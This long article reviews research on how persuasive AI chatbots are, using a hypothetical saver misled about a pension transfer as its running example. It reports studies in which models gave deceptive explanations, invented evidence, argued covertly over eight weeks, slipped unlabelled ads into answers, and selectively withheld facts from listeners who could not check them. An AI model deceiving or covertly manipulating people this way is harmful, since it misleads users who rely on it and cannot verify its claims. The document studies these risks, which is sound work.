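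In the quiz, though, about half the advice was wrong, so people had many chances to catch a mistake. A chatbot that makes one false claim in five, mostly on subjects its user knows nothing about, gives that user far fewer chances.

Confident wording may have influenced people more than accuracy did. Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more than the human persuaders did, and a statistical analysis suggested that this explained part of its advantage. But these words may only accompany other persuasive features of its messages, and they didn't explain AI's lead in the 2026 political experiments. If they do make people more likely to accept an answer, they are a poor guide to its accuracy, because an AI can use them just as easily when it is wrong.

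### False premises and bad inferences

Someone who can't tell whether a premise is true may still notice that it doesn't support the conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, tested 1,192 Americans, about half of them on news headlines and the rest on trivia. Each person rated how true 20 statements seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, and could change each rating after receiving feedback from an AI. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is true", and others also saw an explanation. The feedback on each statement could be honest or deceptive.

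The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, write the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is FALSE because...". They then chose honest and deceptive explanations that were similar in length, tone and difficulty, so that style would be unlikely to explain a difference in persuasion.

A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, and an explanation added another 0.3. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest explanations did. Danry and colleagues suggest that the deceptive ones may have been more novel or emotional.

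A simpler possibility is that people who already lean towards the right answer have little reason to change it when the AI agrees with them, but their answers can move much further when a deceptive AI contradicts them. The result shows that false explanations could shift people's answers substantially, but not that people prefer falsehoods to truths.

When the AI gave a deceptive explanation for a false headline, people who said they knew more about the headline believed it slightly more than others did. They rated their own knowledge, though, and some may have been overconfident. People who trusted AI more were more inclined to accept a verdict given without an explanation, but trust didn't significantly increase the extra effect of an explanation. Deference may therefore explain much of the response to the verdict but not the added effect of the explanation.

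Belief in false headlines was about 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanations for them were logically invalid than when the explanations were valid. The researchers called an explanation logically invalid if it could be true without making the verdict true. For example, to support a headline about Newsmax planning to expand, one explanation said that the American broadcaster backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be true of a company with no plans to expand.

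People therefore seem to have caught bad inferences better than false premises. That makes sense, because they could check the inference by reading the explanation but needed to know something about Newsmax to question the premises. But the evidence is modest. The effect appeared only for false headlines, and when the AI argued that a true headline was false, invalid explanations were not significantly less persuasive than valid ones. The experiment also didn't vary premises and inferences separately to see which kind of fault people noticed more.

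At least one of the trivia questions is mislabeled. Danry and colleagues give "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement, and treat the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who believed that explanation ended up with an accurate belief. The results described here come from the headlines. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, reports only on the 589 people who rated headlines.

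People are probably worse at noticing bad inferences when the facts are at least suggestive. Costello and colleagues found that even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting conspiracy theories, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, nearly as much as in the other conversations. An AI can lead people to a false conclusion by picking out suspicious facts, leaving out context and putting true statements side by side so that they seem connected. Even an AI told to use only accurate claims raised belief a little in this way.

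A listener who could spot every false statement would still be vulnerable to this sort of argument. If the chatbot told Ruth that the private fund had hired a famous manager, she might well ask what that had to do with her pension. Ten years of good returns are obviously relevant, so it is much harder to see that they don't show she should move.

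## What individual conversation adds

The private fund could have printed its ten years of good returns in a leaflet, and Ruth might have drawn the same wrong conclusion from them. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer Ruth's objections as she raises them and tailor its case to personal data such as her age and job. It may remember what she told it last month, and if she talks to it every day, she may come to think of it as a friend. People often call all of this personalised persuasion, but any of these things can happen without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

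### Answering objections

In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some people read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI model, while others had a conversation with one. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and conversation with it moved opinion by 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and conversation by 3.60 points more. The researchers reported these gains as 41% and 52%, but the first percentage doesn't match the point figures, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.

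Some of the gain may come from extra claims, since a conversation has room for more of them than a message. The average conversation in these experiments had 5.6 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, those would be worth 1.7 points even if the message had contained none, so extra claims would explain at most about half of the gains of 2.94 and 3.60 points. The true share could be larger, because the experiments also included small, weak models, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 probably made more claims than the average model.

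Time could matter too. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. Someone who spends nine minutes on a subject may think of reasons of her own. Researchers could test this by giving a second group the AI's side of someone else's conversation to read at the same pace. Both groups would see the same claims for the same length of time, but only one would get answers to its own objections.

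*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation. GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration (1,862 people) or on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). A single generic message worked about as well as a six-turn conversation, and most versions moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points, roughly half the gains that Hackenburg and colleagues reported.

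The difference may lie in what the AI said. When Argyle and colleagues summarised the core argument of each message and conversation in one sentence, the summaries were much the same, so conversation may add little if it only spreads the same argument over several turns. Their chats also lasted a few minutes at most, which left little time for objections. In another version, the AI drew out people's own reasons for changing their minds and offered no arguments or information. This version often had the weakest effect, which suggests that being listened to isn't enough to persuade people.

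In the conspiracy experiments, a single message that addressed a person's own reasons had most of the effect of a full conversation, while a general list of facts had very little. The comparison is loose because the experiments differed and covered different theories, but it suggests that the AI mainly needs information about those reasons. If Ruth says she is afraid of a stock market crash just before she retires, the chatbot can address that fear in its next reply, while the writer of a leaflet has to guess what worries her.

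The chat format itself may not matter much. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that sponsored products sold more when a chatbot argued for them than when search results displayed them prominently. Just displaying them prominently in a chat did not clearly increase sales over search results.

### Tailoring to personal data

Much of the worry about tailoring goes back to claims that the firm Cambridge Analytica had used personal data to target voters in 2016. Early experiments with AI had conflicting results. Matz and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to match messages to people's personalities or political leanings. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found the matched messages more persuasive and were willing to pay or donate more. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that tailoring political messages with AI made them little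 more persuasive.

The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had people debate either another person or GPT-4. In the basic version McKenna describes, neither side knew anything about the other, and GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the humans. In another version, GPT-4 received its opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics, and it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties. If half of all comparisons had been ties, GPT-4 would have been more persuasive in 32% of them all and the humans in 18%.

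Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from tailoring in 2025. They gave some AI models a person's initial rating of the issue and written explanation for it. They also used such information, along with nine demographic and political facts, to train models or to choose between possible replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

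The two results are closer than they look, because the 64% figure comes from comparing a tailored AI with humans, and the 0.43-point gain comes from comparing a tailored AI with an untailored one. To put them on the same scale, suppose people's final opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points. If we pick one person at random who had a tailored chat and one who had an untailored chat, a 0.43-point gain means the first would agree more with the position being argued 50.6% of the time. In the 2026 experiments, AI had an 8.2-point lead over ordinary members of the public. By the same calculation, a person persuaded by AI would agree more than a person persuaded by a human 61% of the time. So an AI could beat humans about as often as GPT-4 did without gaining much from personal data.

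That doesn't fully explain the debates, because GPT-4 without personal data only matched the humans. The personal data may have helped, but a clear lead in only one version doesn't establish that the two versions differ. Salvi and colleagues also had a much smaller sample than Hackenburg and colleagues.

The format could also matter. In an open conversation, even an AI that starts with no personal data soon learns what the other person thinks, because she tells it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured what advance information adds to a conversation that already responds to the listener. A structured debate may give an AI fewer chances to learn what the person thinks, which would make a profile more useful.

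Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose an argument about charges moves half of savers by 9 points and the other half by 8, while an argument about tax moves the first half by 8 and the second by 9. An AI that used the same argument on everyone would move savers by 8.5 points on average. One that always chose the better argument for each person would move them by 9, so even perfect tailoring would add only half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues think the small gain they found fits theories that people respond to political messages in much the same way.

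It is also easy to mistake the effect of a good argument for the effect of tailoring. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. In three of them, the AI tailored its replies to every participant's political preferences, and a later analysis ranked tailoring as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included a group that received untailored replies, and the difference between the tailored and untailored groups was not significant.

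### Tailoring for people with no prior knowledge

Yazan and colleagues' experiment is closer to Ruth's case, because no participant could have known the subject. They invented a city called Harborview that was planning a flood barrier, and asked 407 British adults whether to approve the budget that an expert panel recommended for its risks. Participants then talked with an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but for some people it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. For some it was also warm, with greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question".

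The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only tailoring or only warmth made it about 7 points less persuasive. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one, perhaps because personal references seem more natural from a friendly speaker.

The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words contained no information about flood barriers. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant. So the experiment is better evidence that this kind of tailoring doesn't help than that it does harm. If Ruth's chatbot compared pension charges to slugs eating her seedlings, she might find the explanation easier to follow, but she would have no further reason to move her money.

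Tailoring made no detectable difference to people's decisions either. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. Every participant talked with an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have changed their minds without one. The decision had no consequences for them, which may have made it easier to reverse.

A tailored message can fail because it fits the person badly. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first, while appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently raised less than either. An AI that guesses wrongly about Ruth may therefore persuade her less than one that uses a generic message.

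Personal data can change what an AI recommends as well as how it explains the recommendation. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with AI advice more, in two of three tasks, when its explanations used their own criteria for the decision. But people relied less on an AI that imitated the way their social group speaks. Some tailoring of content is good advice. Ruth is 47, so she has about twenty years to recover from a fall in the market, and an adviser who ignored her age would be giving her bad advice.

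### Working out what a listener knows and wants

A persuader may benefit most from knowing that Ruth has never thought about losing her employer's contributions. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model could discover and use this kind of information. Theory of mind is the ability to explain people's behaviour by what they believe and want. Planning with it means using that understanding to decide what to say.

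One study used a game with three policy proposals, each of which affected three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knew all nine effects, but the listener didn't know four of them. The listener would prefer the persuader's proposal if she learned two particular effects, but a different one if she learned them all. The persuader therefore had to tell her about those two and withhold the rest.

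Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in persuasion games. In half the games, the persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted, while in the rest the persuader had to ask or work it out. In the first experiment, the listener was a bot that changed its choice only when new facts gave it a reason to. In the second, the listeners were people with preferences the researchers had assigned, and in the third, people used their own preferences.

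| Listener | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, visible | Humans, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the listener was a bot, o3 did very well if it could see the listener's knowledge and preferences, but no better than chance if it had to find them out. When the listeners were people, o3 no longer did worse than human persuaders in the games where this information was hidden, though its apparent lead was not significant. Yet in the hidden games of the third experiment, o3 asked an average of only 0.6 questions about what the listener knew or wanted and disclosed 5.1 facts, while human persuaders asked 1.3 questions and disclosed 2.6 facts.

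o3 could persuade people without first working out what they knew. People often volunteer what they want, and they may respond to a large number of facts even when many aren't the ones they were missing. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that tailoring had a small benefit.

The 94% suggests that the right information about a listener could still be very valuable, but it comes from only 18 games, and the 43% comes from 23. Moore and colleagues excluded more than half the games in that experiment, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't match the preferences she had given in a survey. When they relaxed this rule, o3's gain from seeing the listener's knowledge and preferences was no longer significant. Newer models may also be better than o3 at asking questions and using the answers.

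### Remembering past conversations

A chatbot that remembers Ruth could learn about her without a questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues tested the effect of an AI's memory with 992 people, who talked with it about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI had no personal information, one had summaries of the earlier conversations, and one had a profile based on a long survey.

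Over the five days, people felt closer to the AI and thought it more competent and useful, whether or not it had memory or profiles. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to take the AI's advice than those in the group without personal information. The AI's instructions to personalise may have made it seem presumptuous. Its memory can't have been the cause, because it had nothing to remember yet. Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups.

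On the last day, everyone did a task in which the AI suggested new uses for a household object. People who had talked with the version that remembered them accepted impossible suggestions no more often than the group without personal information. They accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average, which may mean that memory made them slightly more receptive but not more gullible. However, this result was exploratory, and the researchers hadn't corrected it for the number of comparisons.

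Another result could matter more for someone like Ruth. After five days, people who had talked with the version without personal information or the version with memory felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The survey group felt as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. Every group talked with an AI, so the experiment can't show that the conversations caused the decline. But if daily chatbot use makes Ruth more reluctant to ring her pension scheme, she may never learn what the chatbot left out.

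A regular user builds up a much longer history than five days of conversation. After two years, Ruth's chatbot might have information about her debts, her health and every large purchase she has regretted. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI with a real history of that length is better at changing a person's mind.

Researchers are already working on systems that could use a person's history to persuade them. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes a method for using people's past writing to predict what will persuade them. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory for an AI that tries to persuade the same user over several years. It records what they discussed, how trusting and receptive the user is, which strategies have worked, and how the user negotiates. Unlike the private fund's software, which learned what works on savers in general, a system like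 this could learn what works on Ruth.

### Friendship and flattery

In *Artificial Influence*, an early paper on the subject, Burtell and Woodside (2023) expected increasingly human-like AI systems to form ongoing relationships with users and become more persuasive as a result. That is plausible, since people generally listen to their friends. But most experiments on these relationships measure how people feel about the AI, not whether they believe what it tells them.

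Akbulut and colleagues describe an experiment by Kirk and colleagues (2025) in which an AI that sought a relationship with its users somewhat affected how attached they became. Memory didn't make the AI more appealing, but it did make people more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed how much people trusted it and how empathetic they found it, but didn't consistently change what they gave.

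People who like an AI may even be less likely to believe it. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who trusted the assistant's competence more moved further from the experts, but those with more emotional trust in it moved less. These are correlations, and Yazan and colleagues measured trust only after people had decided. Wardle and colleagues interpret complaints that the conspiracy chatbot was naive as a sign that seeing an AI as human-like can also make it less persuasive.

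Flattery can mean praising people or agreeing with them. Praise didn't help the flood-barrier assistant, but it never took the listener's side. Akbulut and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues in which an AI took people's side in their personal conflicts, which made them less inclined to behave considerately towards the other person. Agreement can therefore affect what people intend to do. Ruth already likes the sound of her friend's fund, so a chatbot that simply agreed with her might be enough to make her sign.

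It is harder to say whether flattery would make her believe something she had no wish to believe. These experiments don't show whether months of friendly conversation would make her more likely to accept a wrong figure for the fund's charges. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may respond quite differently from someone who started using it twelve minutes ago.

### A case that nobody else sees

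Even if tailoring adds little to persuasion on average, a private conversation keeps an argument from other people who could correct it. Suppose the private fund put its case to 500 savers at a public meeting and left out the employer's contributions. If each saver independently had a 1% chance of noticing the omission and speaking up, the chance that at least one would do so would be more than 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), compared with 1% for a saver in a private chat. If somebody at the meeting did speak up, Ruth would hear the objection even though she couldn't have thought of it herself.

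Tailoring could remove even that small chance. An AI that knew which savers worked in payroll could tell them about the contributions and explain why the fund was still a good choice, then leave the contributions out when talking to Ruth. Only people who couldn't notice the omission would get the misleading version. Moore and colleagues' game rewards the same skill, since the persuader wins by finding out what a listener doesn't know and telling her only part of it.

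One reply is that a good human adviser also speaks to people privately and adapts to what they know. Patients want their doctor to discuss a diagnosis in private, for example. A chat also leaves a written record that Ruth could show to her pension scheme, whereas she might forget much of what an adviser said.

Both points are fair, but a transcript helps only if she thinks to show it to someone, and she has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. It would also show only what she was told. Somebody would have to collect and compare many conversations to discover that the fund was telling different savers different things. A doctor's private advice is less worrying because colleagues can review the notes and the doctor has no reason to hide the same fact from every patient who doesn't know it.

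Public argument doesn't always protect people, either. Gorgias boasted that an orator could out-argue a doctor in front of an assembly that heard them both. An audience helps Ruth only if somebody in it knows about pensions and the others are willing to listen to that person.

### Who supplies the arguments

McKenna sees a more serious danger in who provides the arguments than in how persuasive AI is in any one conversation. He compares public debate to a marketplace. Most questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of them all, so people rely on friends, universities, newspapers and think tanks for them. In a healthy marketplace, the arguments people come across are a fair sample of the ones that exist.

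People need time and effort to produce arguments, but an AI system can produce huge numbers of them within minutes. Only a few companies can afford to build the leading systems. McKenna therefore fears that those companies could decide which arguments most people hear, and in what proportion. This could happen even if the companies meant well, every argument was sound and AI was no more persuasive than a human. If the companies were wrong about which arguments were good, their mistakes would spread to everyone.

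This worry differs from the one about private persuasion because it would remain even if a chatbot gave every saver the same published answer. Experts could check that answer, but everyone would still get their arguments from one source. If Ruth's friend, her brother and a colleague all recommended the fund after asking the same chatbot, she might not know that their opinions weren't independent.

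Cheaper models may weaken part of McKenna's argument. When Hackenburg and colleagues used their reply-choosing model with Llama3.1-8B, a small open-source model, Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Small organisations can therefore produce persuasive arguments too. But they also need an audience, and a company whose chatbot millions of people already consult has a large advantage in reaching one.

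McKenna also considers an argument based on John Stuart Mill's view that people who know only their own side of a case don't understand even that side. If people get all their arguments ready-made from AI, a society might eventually have nobody who could explain why its beliefs were right. McKenna accepts that instant summaries will greatly change how people use knowledge, but he doesn't see why people would stop examining questions for themselves.

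Conversation with an AI could even make it easier for them to do so. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that AI agents should help individuals seek the truth, in place of centrally controlled digital rhetoric. A novice can question a chatbot, which she can't do with a leaflet and may be too embarrassed to do with a busy adviser. It will explain what a defined contribution scheme is even if she has already asked three times.

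Ruth can ask a useful question without knowing what is missing. She could ask what she would lose by leaving her present scheme, or how someone would argue for staying. An ordinary chatbot with no information about her scheme could still tell her that employers often stop contributing when people leave, and that she should check with hers. That answer could be worth £1,600 a year to her. The fund's chatbot would probably be less helpful, because the fund's software would have picked its answer to that question, too, for how many people it got to sign.

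## Whether the effects appear in everyday life

In recent experiments, a single conversation with an AI system has often moved people's opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so if everyday conversations had the same effect, chatbots could be changing many minds. Sceptics see little sign of this. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use this technology, and asks where the effects are. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI systems are persuasive but thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that shifting a view the person already holds is harder still.

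### Getting people to listen

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it. Roughly,

average effect on everyone targeted = share who receive the message × average shift among those who do.

In an experiment, close to 100% of people engage in the conversation because researchers pay them to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the 14-minute conversations in their 2026 experiments would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Their participants also heard only one side of the argument about a policy that some of them may never have cared about. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion" and suspects that people who sign up for it don't hold their views very strongly.

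Outside experiments, the share of people who engage with a persuasive chatbot can be tiny. Some campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI chatbots to text voters. A partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political says in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that the firm sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. He was impressed that people engaged. Tadepalli draws the opposite lesson from similar figures for one campaign, in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

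If a campaign with those rates texted 100,000 voters, about 1,700 would reply and between 170 and 340 would stay. In the 2025 election experiments, roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched the candidate they said they would vote for, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). If the chatbot did as well with the voters who stayed, it would win 17 to 34 votes. Even that estimate may be too high because voting intentions aren't votes, as David Rand, one of the researchers, warns. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), he also says that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which is the sceptics' main point.

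A campaign can tolerate a low response rate if sending another 100,000 texts costs very little. But Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving of about a quarter to a half is useful, but much smaller than one might expect when the arguments themselves are almost free.

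### The midterm elections

NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that advertisers spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the midterms, over 90% of it for Republicans, many of whom lost. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

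This is weak evidence about conversations with AI, because a video can't respond to a viewer's doubts. A strategist also told NHPR that AI ads like these often became absurd. One showed a Democratic candidate and his allies in a Trojan horse, plotting to take over Michigan. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. If the AI ads worked as well as ordinary ones, a four-point polling error could have hidden their effect.

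Foreign influence campaigns have done badly too. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that, according to the analysis firm Graphika, three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from their own circles. Because these operations mostly failed to find an audience, they provide little evidence of what would have happened if they had found one. Experts also told CNA that some operations may not have come to light yet.

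Members of Reddit's r/ChangeMyView post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. In a field experiment summarised in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers secretly added AI-written comments to these discussions. Gülen (2025) reports in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* that the AI comments were better at changing minds than human ones. Nobody had paid the members to read the comments, so AI can persuade people outside paid surveys. But the members had asked for counterarguments, which few people do when they use social media.

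### Eight weeks of covert argument

An AI system could avoid the problem of attention by slipping its arguments into conversations people are already having. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified version of the chatbot. The third also used the unmodified version, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

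| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Equivalent on a question with two possible answers | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

These percentage points refer to the share of people who chose one answer over the other, so the effects are easier to compare with earlier results in standard deviations. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier, the open conversation moved opinions by about 7 points and the covert arguments moved them by 0.7. The effect of the open conversation was roughly the size found in other experiments, and about ten times that of eight weeks of covert argument.

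Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Their study is the best evidence the sceptics have on political opinion. It is a randomised experiment, so no one has to guess what an election would have looked like without AI.

It is less clear why the covert arguments did so little. People may seldom have raised the policy, and the one-point average presumably includes some who never did. If only one person in ten had discussed it, an average of one point could mean a shift of ten points among those who had. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose may also make fewer claims than one that can argue openly. And the effect of an argument made in the first week had up to seven weeks to fade, while the open conversation came at the end.

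These explanations matter for Ruth because her chat is about what the fund wants to influence. Pensions might not come up for months in conversations about recipes and holidays, but Ruth raised the subject in her first message. She would also read a full case for moving, as people did in the open conversation.

Ordinary chatbots may not push people towards a political view. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked 160 Americans to put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote contained an outright recommendation. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier conversations, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party. The researchers didn't measure how the answers affected users, but such answers seem more likely to confirm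 people's opinions than to reverse them.

### How long the effects last

Even when an AI system changes someone's mind, the change may not last long enough to matter. In the 2026 follow-up mentioned earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

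The AI's effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the 2025 experiments. If a 12.9-point effect shrank by 60% every month, less than one point would remain after three months and almost nothing after ten. The experiments used different AI models, so the comparison is rough, but some people seem to have changed their minds permanently, or at least for most of a year.

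The follow-up results also make it less likely that participants had moved their ratings just to please the researchers, since they would have had little reason to keep doing so ten months later. However, Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't registered the follow-up in advance and could survey only those who came back.

The effect on donations did not appear to last. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, people received another £1 and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither those who had talked with AI nor those who had talked with canvassers gave detectably more than the control group. The charity still had the money from the first round, but a political campaign needs its effect to last until the vote, so it would do best to hold its conversations in the final days.

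Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect. The eight-week experiment shows that repetition has little effect when the arguments are covert and come up only by chance. No one yet knows whether a series of open conversations would have more.

### People who come for advice

Unlike participants in political experiments, someone who asks a chatbot about a rash, a tenancy agreement or a pension wants an answer, may already trust the system, and can act on the answer immediately. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, found sizable effects on behaviour as well as on attitudes.

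People asking for advice often have no view of their own for the AI to overcome. Political experiments give some idea of how much this could matter. Chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters towards Kamala Harris by almost four points, according to Vanguard, but moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years and may have had firmer opinions, although the elections differed in other ways too. Voters also keep hearing from the other side after the chat ends, whereas no one is campaigning for Ruth to stay in her pension scheme.

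Advertising is an obvious way to exploit this. In an article republished by Inside Retail, computer scientists Brian Jay Tang and Kang Shin describe an experiment in which they asked 179 people to do everyday tasks online with one of three chatbots. They did not tell participants that the study was about advertising. One chatbot was ordinary, one slipped product suggestions into its answers without saying they were ads, and one labelled its suggestions as sponsored. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan, for example, might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app.

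Half of the people whose chatbot labelled its ads said they hadn't noticed any advertising. Many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions, and some said they had "outsourced" their decisions to it completely. The ads made the chatbot 3–4% worse at many of the tasks, yet many users preferred the answers with ads and found them friendlier and more helpful.

Each of the three groups probably had only about 60 people, and people's own accounts are a poor measure of what influenced them. Participants also had little at stake, so they may have read less carefully than they would if their own savings were involved. But the experiment does show how an advertiser could overcome the sceptics' first obstacle by putting the ad inside an answer that the person has asked for. OpenAI, which has begun showing ads in ChatGPT, says it won't let them alter the chatbot's replies.

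Professionals can be just as easy to steer when a question has no settled answer. An article on the news site Obozrevatel, *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions"), describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts evaluated an advice programme at an imaginary farming cooperative. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and made four technical choices, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the assistant would favour. If the assistant had no influence, the analysts should have agreed with it about half the time, but they agreed 86% of the time. Analysts who already held a view switched in 60% of cases when the assistant disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed.

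The assistant had much less influence on the analysts' final recommendation about whether to expand the programme. When it favoured expansion, 54% of the analysts did too, compared with 36% when it opposed expansion. By then they had their own results and a threshold to compare them with. The assistant's influence may be weaker in ordinary work, because Anthropic had deliberately strengthened its preferences. Following it did no harm, because both options were reasonable. Still, these analysts could have checked its reasoning, and Ruth could not.

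The sceptics' evidence doesn't cover this kind of influence. Tadepalli says he considers only political and social media persuasion, and most of the failures he describes come from AI systems that nobody had asked for advice. He may well be right about those. There is also very little field evidence that chatbots are changing medical, financial or technical decisions on a large scale. In the Burges Salmon survey, about nine people had changed their pension after using AI, and nobody knows what they would have done without it.

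The lack of evidence is less reassuring here than it is in politics. An election produces polls and a public result, so analysts can look for an unexpected swing. If chatbots talked a thousand savers into transfers that each cost £1,600 a year, the total loss would be £1.6 million a year, but it would be spread across a thousand separate pension statements. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give a random group of savers access to a chatbot, then compare their pension decisions with those of the other savers.

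## What helps listeners who cannot check

One way to protect savers like Ruth is to help them resist bad advice, for example by warning them about chatbots or helping them check what they read. Another is to put limits on the chatbots. The first approach can work even when nobody controls the company behind the chatbot, and it leaves the decision to the listener. But Ruth can't check the advice, so there is little point in telling her to check more carefully. Klenk's view that it would be better to regulate manipulators than to train their victims supports the second approach.

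### Making the chatbot stick to the truth

In the second of their four conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. In the third, they imposed a simple limit by instructing the same model to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments.

| | Permission to invent evidence | Instruction to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when promoting a theory, in points | 11.9 | 4.55 |
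| Fall in belief when debunking a theory, in points | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| False claims when promoting | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when debunking | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The instruction reduced the AI's effect by about three-fifths when the AI promoted conspiracy theories, and made no detectable difference when the AI debunked them. The researchers compared separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups, and people in the third experiment were about eleven years younger on average. But age didn't predict how easily the AI persuaded people, and debunking worked about as well in both experiments, so the instruction is the most likely explanation.

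It worked partly because the model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, or between seven and eight points. By a rough calculation, a little over half of the reduction in the model's overall effect came from weaker arguments, and the rest came from the conversations in which it didn't promote the theory.

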